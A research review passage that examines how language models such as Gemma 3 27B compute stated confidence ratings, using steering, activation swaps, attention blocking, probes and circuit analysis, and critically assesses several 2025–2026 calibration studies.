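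Sampling is still the right standard for finding out what else a model might have answered, and Kirchhof and colleagues say explicitly that they mean only this by a model's beliefs. Sampling is less suitable for judging whether a hedge reflects the model's internal state. Suppose a model answers Toulouse every time and adds that it may be wrong. The summary test and the hedging test would both count the doubt as unfaithful, even if the activations contained a sign of the error. Some of the unneeded alternatives Qwen2.5 72B lists could be cases of this kind. If so, the answers it repeats should be wrong more often when its summary lists alternatives than when it doesn't.

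## Where a confidence score is computed when no reasoning is written

Whether a model's stated confidence reflects anything in its activations depends on how the model produces the number. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced this process in the simplest case, in which a model gives a short answer and then a confidence rating, with no written reasoning in between.

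Researchers have compared two hypotheses about when a model computes its confidence. Under the "just-in-time" hypothesis, the model computes nothing about its confidence until the prompt asks for a rating, and then works one out from the question and the answer. Under the "cached retrieval" hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result in its activations, and retrieves it when the prompt asks for a rating. The user sees the same answer and rating in both cases.

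### The line break after the answer

The prompt in the main experiments shows the model a question and its answer, followed by a line break. It then asks for one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", forbids reasoning, and ends with "Confidence:". The model produces its rating from its activations at that colon.

The line break comes after the answer and before the request for a rating, so a model that processes text from left to right computes its activations there from the question and the answer alone. They would be the same if the next sentence asked for a translation, so any information they contain about the answer's quality can't depend on that request. If changing the activations changes the rating, the model doesn't work out its confidence entirely at the end.

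The last word of the answer also comes before the request for a rating, but the activations there are harder to interpret because they represent the word itself as well. If the answer is "form" (the name for a hare's nest), changing those activations might change the rating only because the model now has a different answer to rate.

Two details of the design make the evaluation look less automatic than Kumaran and colleagues suggest. The prompt begins with a statement that the model will see an answer it "previously provided", which could hint that a judgment is coming. Also, the model first produced its answers under a prompt with the confidence instructions at the start, so different text came before the answer. The experiments therefore show what the model does when it reads its answer back. This is probably similar to what it did when it first wrote the answer, though the ratings from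 the two prompts correlated at only 0.63.

Telling a model that an answer is its own can also raise its confidence rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* added up the confidence models gave to each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. The ratings for a question should total 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when each option appeared as the model's own answer, and between 135% and 243% when the user supplied it. This effect could make ratings too high in general, but it doesn't explain why a model rates one of its answers higher than another.

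### Steering, restoring, removing and swapping

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, on trivia questions. The model answered 77% of them correctly. Its confidence ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they contained some information about which answers were right.

The researchers began with steering. They took 25 correct answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 correct answers that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Adding the resulting direction at the line break raised the ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect peaked at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but its effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. This order fits retrieval,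 since the information would have to be at the line break before the model could retrieve it at the colon.

The next test, corrupt-and-restore, used 200 answers with high ratings. Overwriting the answer drops the rating to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break, at layer 25 alone, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, so a rating that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05 would return to about 0.27. Restoring the token after the line break recovered nothing (−1.4%). Restoring the final colon after layer 30 recovered almost everything, but this is less informative because the model produces its rating directly from that position.

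To test whether the model needs these activations, Kumaran and colleagues replaced them at one layer with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removes whatever is specific to the current answer. The ratings were partly disrupted when the activations were replaced at the line break, with the largest effect at layer 25, and at the final colon after layer 30. Replacing them at the token after the line break again made no difference.

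These results don't rule out that the line break holds only a copy of the answer, which the model rates later. To test this, the researchers replaced the activations at the line break with those from a different question, matched for length. Ratings fell when high-confidence answers received activations from low-confidence ones, and rose in the reverse swap. Swaps between answers with similar ratings controlled for the disruption that any foreign activations would cause. The effect beyond this control peaked at layer 26. If the line break held only a copy of the answer, the other answer's confidence level shouldn't have mattered in this way.

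The researchers also concluded that the altered activations stayed within the natural variation between questions, but their own figures show an exception at the stronger of the two main steering settings. There, the altered activations had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.995 to the originals, while 95% of natural pairs were above about 0.997. The weaker setting was within or very near the normal range and still changed the ratings. General disruption is an unlikely explanation for these changes, because activations at the token after the line break moved about as far from normal as those at the line break without affecting the rating.

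### Blocking the route to the rating

In the last set of experiments, the researchers switched off attention between chosen positions instead of changing activations, and counted how often the first token of the rating changed as a result.

With the ten-class prompt, stopping the final colon from attending to the line break had no effect. More than a hundred tokens separate the two positions in that prompt, so information could take many indirect routes. The researchers therefore wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocking the same attention in that prompt changed the ratings.

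| Connection blocked | Prompt | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | Both | about 10% |
| Final colon to the token after the line break (control) | Both | about 10% |
| Final colon to line break | Short | about 21% |
| Line break to answer | Short | about 20% |
| All later tokens to line break | Ten classes | 20% |
| All later tokens to last answer token | Ten classes | 50% |
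| The same, but the line break can still attend to it | Ten classes | 20% |
| All later tokens to the whole answer | Ten classes | 70% |
| The same, but the line break can still attend to it | Ten classes | 40% |

In the short prompt, blocking the line break from the answer had the largest effect around layers 22 to 28, and blocking the colon from the line break had the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. The information therefore seems to go from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

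Kumaran and colleagues say that these results rule out just-in-time computation, and they do rule out one form of it, in which the model computes a rating at the final colon by attending back to the question and answer. But the words of the request also come after the answer and can attend to it. When only the line break could attend to the answer, 40% of the ratings still changed, which suggests that later tokens normally contribute something too. If part of the evaluation is spread over the hundred or so tokens of the ten-class request, interventions on one token at a time could easily miss it.

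The effects are also modest. Blocking the colon from the line break changed about a fifth of the ratings, and the control alone would account for about half of those changes. Partial recovery in the restoring test is less of a problem, because the researchers restored only one position at one layer while the corrupted answer continued to affect everything else. They describe retrieval as the dominant but not the only route in the settings they studied. The experiments establish that the route exists but don't measure how much it contributes.

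### Stated confidence and log-probabilities

The most obvious possibility is that the line break stores the answer's token log-probability. The model might then report high confidence simply because it had assigned a high probability to the word "form".

To test this, the researchers summarized the token log-probabilities of each answer in six ways: the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, first value and last value. The best single measure, the minimum, explained 10.1% of the variance in stated confidence. All six together explained 10.0%, so the measures contain largely the same information. Adding the activations at the line break raised the total by 38 percentage points, to about 48%.

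The mean log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the stated ratings. The model's token probabilities were therefore a useful signal of correctness, but its ratings mostly reflected something else. This agrees with the weak relation that Kumar and colleagues found between token probabilities and stated confidence in GPT-4 and other models.

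A comparison of this kind depends on the prompt used to obtain the log-probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. After a bare question, the token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 of the stated confidence. After the prompt that had produced the answer, its AUROC rose to 0.757. A researcher could therefore find either measure superior, depending on the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues took their log-probabilities from the original run, which is the more favorable choice, so a badly chosen context probably isn't why those log-probabilities explained so little.

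The researchers also intervened at the colon just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. If the rating were a report of those probabilities, changing the activations there should change the rating, but steering, restoring and removing them all had no effect. A probe there explained only about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break. These probes were tuned differently from the ones behind the 38% figure. The test covers only the first token, since the model computes the probabilities of later tokens within the answer.

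Token probabilities can still be a meaningful kind of confidence. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models simple visual judgments, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. They measured the gap between the logits of the two possible answers, which are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. Among equally difficult images, answers with a larger gap were more likely to be right. As the images became easier, the gap grew on correct answers and usually shrank on wrong ones. This would be expected if the gap measures evidence, because an error on an easy image would have to be a narrow misjudgment. A model can evidently have one signal involved in choosing the answer and another behind the number it states.

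### What else the stored signal might be

The extra 38 points show that the activations predict the rating, but not what the activations represent. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But activations at the line break also contain the question's topic, its obscurity and the type of answer it has. A model that gave lower ratings to all questions about minor football clubs would produce some of the same result without evaluating its answers. The signal could also be closer to a readiness to commit to an answer than to an estimate of whether the answer is right. The 38-point figure comes from layer 40, well after the layers where interventions at the line break had most effect, so some of the information behind it may not reach the rating.

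A follow-up by largely the same team, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence that the signal concerns the answer. The team showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether each was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of the correct answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Log-probabilities did not predict which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.48), but its earlier stated confidence did (0.74), and a probe at the line break predicted this better still (0.96). The probe's scores correlated at 0.60 with stated confidence and 0.21 with log-probability.

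The causal tests in this study gave slightly different results from the earlier ones. After the researchers corrupted the answer, restoring the activations at the line break at layer 30 recovered about 74% of the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But removing the activations at the line break alone had no effect on this ability. At some layers, removing the activations at both the line break and the last answer token did more damage than removing only those at the last answer token. The line break therefore seems to hold one of at least two copies of the evaluation. This copy is sufficient to drive the verdict but not necessary for it.

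Smaller models may hardly evaluate the answer. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) sampled up to 30 different answers to the same question from each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, then compared the ratings the model would give to its own answers. For most pairs of answers, the ratings were nearly the same. Some of these answers were probably rewordings of each other, which should get the same rating, but they also found that little attention flowed from the rating to the answer. Direct attention should be low if the model retrieves a stored evaluation, as in the blocking experiments. However, their measure also counts indirect routes, so retrieval doesn't fully explain the result.

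Kim and Kang found something similar when they supplied the answers. Stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and it was higher for the model's own wrong answers. In the follow-up study, the larger Gemma model was much better at rejecting unrelated answers than plausible wrong ones. Perhaps the model evaluates answers only coarsely, so it can tell that "board game" is not an occupation but often misses that "architect" is the wrong occupation for a politician.

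The rating can also change after retrieval. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of components in two 3-billion-parameter models, mostly in the middle and late layers, pushes ratings upward at the final token of the prompt. Cutting 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings over low ones.

To see what these components respond to, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answers with other answers. The preference for high ratings fell by 8.5 points on their logit scale when they substituted the correct answer, by 7.7 for a plausible wrong answer and by 8.7 for an unrelated one. The drop was almost the same whether the new answer was true or false. However, the researchers had chosen cases in which the correct answer lowered the model's confidence. In cases where the correct answer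 raised it, they found a different set of components, and the top ten in each set had no members in common.

These findings are compatible with retrieval. A model could store a fairly informative evaluation at the line break and then inflate it in the last steps before the rating. The stored evaluation and the inflation would both cause the rating, so a full explanation would have to mention both.

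### The check on a reasoning model

The main experiments suppressed written reasoning, but many current models reason at length before they answer. The researchers therefore repeated some of the tests on Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral AI. It wrote a reasoning trace and an answer, then rated its confidence in the answer. About 92% of its ratings were "Almost certain", which left few low ratings to study.

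Restoring the activations at the line break after the answer again recovered a substantial part of the confidence, even though the researchers had corrupted the question, the trace and the answer. Swapping activations also changed the confidence, mainly from low to high. But removing the activations at the line break had no more effect than removing those at the next token. Probes showed that information about the coming rating built up over the trace, whose last token held about as much of it as the line break did. This suggests that the model could get its confidence from the trace without the activations at the line break.

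This extends the result to answers that follow reasoning, but not to ratings that the model reasons about. The request still forbade any explanation, so the model went straight from the finished answer to the rating. The main findings also held for Qwen 2.5 7B, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and for ratings from 0 to 100. In all of these settings, the model has a separate answer to evaluate before it gives the number. A bare forecast has no such answer, so the experiments don't show where its probability comes from.

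### Consequences for explanations

If a user asks a model why it rated its answer "Highly likely", the explanation comes after the rating and so cannot have caused it. Based on these experiments, much of the cause may have been in place before the user asked for a rating. A faithful explanation would have to describe an evaluation that the model made without writing anything down.

Asking for the reasons first doesn't entirely avoid the problem. The model has already passed the line break when it starts to write them, so the stored evaluation can influence the reasons, the rating or both. If the evaluation is low, for instance, the model may generate reasons for doubt to match, then state a low number that it would have stated anyway. The experiments allowed no reasoning before the rating, so they can't show how often this happens.

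A model that rates its answer from a stored evaluation may have no insight into why the answer is good or bad, because it needs only the level of that evaluation to state a rating. In the steering experiment, one direction raised or lowered the ratings of answers to unrelated questions. In the swaps, a level of confidence formed on one question changed the rating of another. The part of the signal that changes the rating therefore seems to work without any details of the particular question or answer. An explanation needs those details, such as that the word "form" is familiar in connection with hares, or that two similar names are candidates for the same answer. Nobody in these studies asked the models for such reasons.

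The swap experiment could be extended to test these explanations. A researcher could transfer the activations at the line break from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one and, if the rating drops, ask the model to explain the lower rating. The drop would be caused by a question that was not in that conversation. If the model gave specific reasons for doubting the current answer, those reasons would be false as an account of the drop, even if they sounded sensible.

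## Why stated confidence departs from a model's internal signal of being right

A model can hold useful information about whether an answer is right and still state a confidence that poorly matches its accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above average token probability. Probes often do better than stated confidence. One that Sarfati and colleagues trained on a forecasting model had less than half the expected calibration error of the model's own probabilities.

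Researchers have proposed different explanations for the gap between a model's stated confidence and its internal signal. The model may fail to use the signal when it writes the number, something may push the number upward, or the number may measure something other than the chance that the answer is right.

### Two nearly unrelated directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most of the work used base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. One prompt had the model solve a problem, another had it only rate its chance of solving the problem, and a joint prompt had it do both.

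Researchers trained one probe to predict how often the model solved each problem in repeated attempts, using activations from the prompt that asked it to solve the problem. They trained a second probe to predict stated confidence, using activations from the prompt that asked the model to rate its confidence. Both probes worked on new questions. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

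Each of these probes is a weighted sum of activations, so its weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs for an accurate rating but doesn't use it.

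The cosine is weak evidence for that, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles. Their cosine is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, which gives 0.017, so a value below 0.04 is close to what chance would produce.

Probes at right angles can also give nearly the same readings. Suppose two activations rise and fall together across questions, with a correlation of 0.9. A probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine of 0, but their readings correlate at 0.9. The correlation between two probes' readings is

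r = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The cosine is the same formula without Σ.

Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection. Using the same activations, they found ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence. When they removed the ten accuracy directions, the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. When they removed the ten confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. The highest correlation they found between combinations of readings from the two sets of directions was 0.40, and in most layers the maximum was between 0.23 and 0.36. These results are much better evidence than the cosine, and they suggest that the two signals overlap weakly rather than not at all.

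Even so, much of this geometry would follow from the ratings themselves, so it is partly a redescription of the gap between ratings and accuracy rather than an explanation of it. If a model's ratings hardly correlate with its accuracy, good probes for the two will have weakly correlated readings, whatever made the ratings bad.

Another problem with the original cosine is that it uses different prompts. At the end of the solving prompt, the model is about to start a solution, and at the end of the rating prompt it is about to write a number, so it could represent the same information differently in the two places. Applying the accuracy probe to activations from the rating prompt would help. If the probe still predicted accuracy there, the information would at least be available where the model is about to write its number.

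### Rating and solving in one prompt

Miao and Ungar also calculated a confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low stated confidence from those for high stated confidence, and calculated an accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 with the rating prompt and fell as low as −0.63 with the joint prompt. They call this the *reasoning contamination effect* and suggest that hard problems produce strong activity related to effort, which the model then treats as a sign of confidence.

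The name doesn't fit the experiment well. The joint prompt asks for the rating first and the solution second, and the activations come from the last token of the prompt, when the model has read the instruction to solve the problem but hasn't written anything. The rating prompt also ends with "Confidence:", where the model chooses its number, while the joint prompt ends with instructions for formatting the answer.

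A cosine of −0.63 is far outside the range for random directions, but that comparison overstates how unusual it is because activations vary mostly along a few directions. Two differences between averages can therefore line up, or point opposite ways, for incidental reasons. If a model gave long problems higher ratings and also failed them more often, problem length alone could produce a negative cosine. However, Miao and Ungar found that steering stated confidence during joint generation made the model worse at solving problems, which suggests that the two tasks interfere in some way.

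### Steering the number to match a probe

For the repair, the researchers first needed a direction in the model's activations that changes its stated confidence. They asked for confidence ratings with 11 versions of the prompt, one of which told the model to assume that it was probably wrong. For each question, they took the model's average activations when it gave ratings above 75% and subtracted the average when it gave ratings below 25%. Comparing ratings of the same question cancels out its topic and difficulty but not the differences between prompts, so the direction may partly represent having read a cautious or an encouraging prompt.

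On mathematics problems, steering along such a direction raised Llama's average rating from 45% to 86% with the strongest upward push and lowered it to 18% with the strongest downward push. A direction derived from mathematics also shifted ratings on other subjects for Llama and Mistral, but it moved Qwen's averages by only about 11 points between the strongest downward and upward pushes.

To correct the model's stated confidence, the researchers first use a probe to predict its accuracy on a question. They then apply the steering strength that, on earlier questions, produced an average stated confidence closest to that prediction. For Llama, a strength of −0.5 gave an average stated confidence of 29%, so a question with a predicted accuracy of 30% would get roughly that strength. Expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360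 to 0.107 for Qwen.

This is limited evidence for the diagnosis. The probe supplies the number and the steering makes the model write it, so the repair would work even if the probe used information that doesn't normally affect the rating. The probe's own estimates would probably score about as well, but Miao and Ungar don't include them in their comparison. The reported Brier scores, as low as 0.021, also may not be comparable with standard ones, because they seem to compare confidence with the share of correct answers over 50 attempts. If the model solves a problem half the time, a rating of 50% would score 0 by that method and 0.25 by the standard one.

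### Components that raise the number

Zhao and colleagues used pairs of prompts to find the circuit that pushes ratings upward just before the model states them. The model first answered a question, then rated its answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt that was identical except that the correct answer replaced the model's own. Any difference between the two runs therefore came from the answer.

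Instead of waiting for the model to write a rating, they compared logits at the point where it was about to:

L = average logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − average logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

Changes in L correlated with changes in the written rating at 0.82 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.73 for Llama-3.2-3B.

On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, L averaged 10.05 for Qwen in the cases used to find the circuit. Since probabilities grow exponentially with logits, a typical high rating was about e^10.05, or 23,000, times as likely as a typical low one. Cutting the circuit's 3,000 connections reduced L by 7.92, or about 79%, but the remaining 2.13 still favored high ratings by about 8 to 1. For Llama, removing about three quarters of L lowered the ratio from about 120 to 1 to about 3 to 1, so both models still preferred high ratings, though much less strongly.

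The circuit seems fairly stable within each model. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other sets of questions. When the researchers used the same method to trace how Qwen retrieves its answers, only about three of the top ten components were also in the top ten for the confidence rating. This supports their view that the model produces its rating largely separately from retrieving the facts behind its answer.

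### Whether the repaired scores still separate right from wrong

Zhao and colleagues tried two repairs on the ten most important components. In one, they replaced the components' outputs by their averages over the runs with correct answers. In the other, they subtracted part of the average difference between the paired runs. Replacing the outputs cut Llama's ECE on PopQA from 0.570 to 0.018, where 0 is perfect.

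A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would also have a perfect ECE. At 20% accuracy, its Brier score would be 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. Llama's Brier score after this repair was 0.161. The table gives the same comparison for other results, using the best Brier score from either repair.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Brier score before | Best after repair | Constant equal to accuracy |
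|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | about 20% (assumed) | 0.495 | 0.146 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | about 17% | 0.430 | 0.130 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | about 21% | 0.485 | 0.159 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 62.5% | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.23 |

Llama's accuracy is a plausible guess for a model of its size. The first two Qwen figures are its average confidence minus its ECE, which is right if the model was overconfident throughout.

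On PopQA, the best repaired scores are slightly better than a constant rating would get, so some separation between right and wrong answers probably remained. On the search-engine questions in NQOpen, the two are almost equal, and on the exam questions in MMLU, a constant rating would have done better than the repaired model. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from lowering the ratings overall. AUROC would settle this, but Zhao and colleagues evaluated the repairs only with ECE, Brier scores and calibration curves.

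They present the repair as further evidence that they found the right circuit, not as the best way to calibrate a model. But anything that lowers an overconfident model's ratings will reduce its ECE. Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts the stated numbers with a fitted curve and leaves the model unchanged, brought Llama's ECE on PopQA down to 0.008.

### Scores that barely depend on the answer

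Seo and colleagues found that models give nearly the same confidence rating to different answers, and they attribute overconfidence to this insensitivity. When they replaced the answer with an equal number of meaningless padding tokens, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still mostly gave high ratings. The models must therefore be relying on something other than the answer, perhaps on how familiar the question looks.

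Their method, ADVICE, fine-tunes a model on one or two thousand trivia questions, each with a right and a wrong answer that the model produced. The training rewards the model for rating the two answers differently, for giving the right one the higher average rating, and for making the two averages add up to 100%. On new trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.56 to 0.77 for Llama. On MMLU, which was not used in training, it rose from 0.50 to 0.66 for Gemma and from 0.51 to 0.69 for Llama. Telling Gemma to take its answer into account raised its AUROC on trivia questions only to 0.54. After training, hiding the answer made the ratings fall substantially.

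Lowering all the ratings uniformly can't produce this rise in AUROC. But the rise doesn't prove that ignoring the answer originally caused the overconfidence, because the model is also trained on which answers are right. An earlier method, ConfTuner, trains ratings to match correctness without requiring them to differ between answers. It did better than ADVICE on Gemma, with 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.76 on MMLU, but worse on Llama.

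Other results suggest that ratings depend on the answer, but only slightly on its truth. In Kim and Kang's experiments, models gave the correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. They gave an answer taken from a different question just 18% on average, so their ratings clearly depended on the answer's content. Writing a correct answer in the benchmark's standard form instead of an accepted alternative raised confidence by 11.4 points, about twice the effect of being correct. The models usually wrote the standard form themselves, so the rating may partly measure how closely an answer resembles what the model would have written. This would also explain why, in the cases Zhao and colleagues selected, replacing the model's own answer reduced the preference for high ratings by about as much whether the new answer was true or false.

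### Readiness to stand by an answer

An earlier paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested four models on multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. The token probability of the chosen answer in the first round predicted whether the model would abstain in the second. Its effect was about ten times as large as those of the other predictors tested. Adding stated confidence improved the prediction, although stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

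They also steered Gemma 3 27B toward high confidence, which made it abstain less, and toward low confidence, which made it abstain more. Part of this result follows from the method, because they derived the steering direction from the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining. In a final test, they told models to abstain below various levels of confidence. The results indicate that models can use their confidence to follow such a rule.

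Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked what stated confidence itself measures. In the first phase, a model answers a question and, in a separate request, rates its answer. In the second, it sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Nothing in the first phase mentions this decision. Kumaran then compares how well the rating predicts the decision and how well it predicts correctness:

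gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered without written reasoning. Their gap for ratings in ten classes ranged from +0.05 to +0.26, with a median of +0.13, compared with a median of +0.02 for token probability. In four reasoning models, the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 comparisons, with a median of +0.16. The contrast between the two measures is less clear in these models because token probability was often no better than stated confidence at identifying correct answers.

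A model's confidence rating may be just a rough estimate of correctness that the model acts on, even if it predicts whether the model withholds an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Suppose a model rates ten answers at 90%, of which seven are right, and ten at 50%, of which five are right, and then withholds every answer it rated 50%. The rating predicts the decision to withhold perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for correctness is only 0.60.

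Kumaran tries to solve this problem by subtracting the part of stated confidence that token probability predicts. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran argues, the remainder would predict neither the decision nor correctness. Its median AUROC was 0.64 for the decision and 0.49, about chance, for correctness. In several cases, answers with a lower remainder were slightly more likely to be right. When Kumaran instead subtracted the part of token probability that stated confidence predicts, the remainder still predicted both, with an AUROC of 0.63 for the decision and 0.69 for correctness.

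This argument doesn't account for errors that affect both the rating and the decision. Suppose two answers have the same token probability and the same chance of being right, but the model overrates one at 90% and underrates the other at 50%. It gives the first answer and withholds the second. The remainder, the part of the rating that token probability doesn't predict, is +20 points for the first and −20 for the second, so it predicts the decision but not correctness. Kumaran found the same pattern, which here results from poor estimates of correctness. The analysis shows that something token probability doesn't capture influences both ratings and decisions. It doesn't show whether that influence is a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about the answer, and Kumaran accepts that a mistaken belief would still count as confidence.

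The evidence from activations is similarly ambiguous. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 at the token just after the answer, before the request for a decision. The probes predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal appears after the model has answered. Even in a model with excellent judgment, the decision could be easier to predict than correctness, because the decision depends only on the model and its input, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have learned. The two probes' directions had a cosine of −0.01, which means little for the same reasons as in Miao and Ungar's study.

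In the steering test, Kumaran subtracted activations for low stated confidence from those for high stated confidence to get a direction, then removed the part it shared with a similar direction for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 toward low confidence along the remainder made it abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. Steering along the part specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained, so abstention depends on both directions. Kumaran didn't try the test on Gemma 3 because the two original directions were so similar, with a cosine of about 0.80, that too little would have remained to interpret.

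### Where the accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from studying different models and asking for different numbers.

| Study | Models | When the model gives its rating | Proposed reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | 7–8 billion parameters, mostly base | Before answering | It doesn't use its information about accuracy |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mainly 3 billion, instruction-tuned | After answering | A few components push the rating up |
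| Seo and colleagues | 7–9 billion, instruction-tuned | After answering | The rating barely depends on the answer |
| Kumaran | 27 billion and larger, and GPT-4o | After answering | The rating reflects readiness to commit |

In Miao and Ungar's study, the model hasn't yet answered when it rates its chance of solving a problem, so its rating can't depend on a particular answer or express confidence in one. The study therefore doesn't test the claim that models ignore their answers, or the stored evaluation found in Gemma at the line break after an answer.

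*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) combines the results of Miao and Ungar with those of Zhao and colleagues, and concludes that models have a good internal signal but fail to transmit it to the stated number. The circuit results support only part of this. If the circuit were keeping a good estimate out of the ratings, weakening it should greatly raise AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. If it adds roughly the same amount to every rating, weakening it should improve calibration error (ECE) and leave AUROC about the same. The Brier scores suggest something closer to the second outcome, at least in 3-billion-parameter models. Reporting AUROC before and after each repair, with a probe's AUROC for comparison, would test this directly.

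Zhao and colleagues cite Seo and colleagues in support of their findings, but the two sets of results partly conflict. If ratings barely depend on the answer, as Seo and colleagues found, they shouldn't drop when someone changes the answer, yet in Zhao and colleagues' circuit study they dropped sharply. The choice of cases may explain this, since Zhao and colleagues looked for the circuit only where inserting the correct answer lowered confidence. Repeating the experiment on all wrong answers, and replacing each with another answer that the same model sometimes gives, would separate the effect of truth from the effect of familiarity. Repeating it on Gemma 3 27B would also show whether the conflict depends on model size, since that model's ratings predicted fairly well which of its own errors it would later reject.

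These differences affect what a faithful explanation would include. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer, states 95% confidence, and explains the number by citing facts that support the answer. If the circuit accounts for most of the number, a faithful explanation would have to mention the model's general tendency to rate its own answers highly. If the number reflects readiness to commit, the facts belong in the explanation only if they made the model readier to give the answer. This kind of explanation is most likely to be faithful when the number reflects a mistaken belief that the answer is correct, because the cited facts may have caused that belief.

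A researcher could separate a mistaken belief from readiness to commit by changing the penalty for an error before asking for the rating. An estimate of correctness should stay the same whether a mistake costs one dollar or a thousand, because the penalty doesn't affect the chance that the answer is right. Readiness to commit should fall as the penalty rises. Kumaran's standard prompt for the decision includes a warning that some questions have no correct option, which is a reason to lower an honest estimate of correctness too. The prompt for this test should therefore give the penalty without mentioning how hard the questions are.

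## Whether long reasoning produces the confidence score or defends it

In most experiments on why stated confidence is inaccurate, models rated themselves without first reasoning in writing. Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of words before they give an answer and a confidence score. If that reasoning includes rival answers, the model could use it to work out its confidence. But the model might settle on an answer early and use the rest of the trace to argue for it. More reasoning would then raise the score without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

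In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) compared two hypotheses about where the confidence score comes from. The first is that the model has a hidden estimate of its chance of being right and can report it directly. The second, which they call self-sampling, is that the model has no reliable estimate until it explores its possible answers in writing, much as one draws samples to compute semantic entropy.

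### Forcing a model to reason for longer

The researchers tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 270 open-ended questions. Two sets of mathematics problems supplied 125 of them, and most of the rest asked for facts. Each run had a fixed budget of reasoning tokens. When the model reached the budget, they cut off its reasoning and made it answer. If it tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait," and it continued. This forces long reasoning even on a question such as which town houses the Fitzwilliam Museum.

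With no reasoning, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, it reached 0.80, and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. On factual questions, the confidence ratings improved although accuracy didn't, so better answers don't fully explain the better ratings.

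The mix of questions may inflate the overall AUROC. It includes both school arithmetic and competition problems, and a model could get a good AUROC just by telling the two apart, once it could reason through the easy ones. But when Podolak and Verma looked at the five source datasets separately, the gap between confidence in right and wrong answers widened in all of them, though the trends were noisy.

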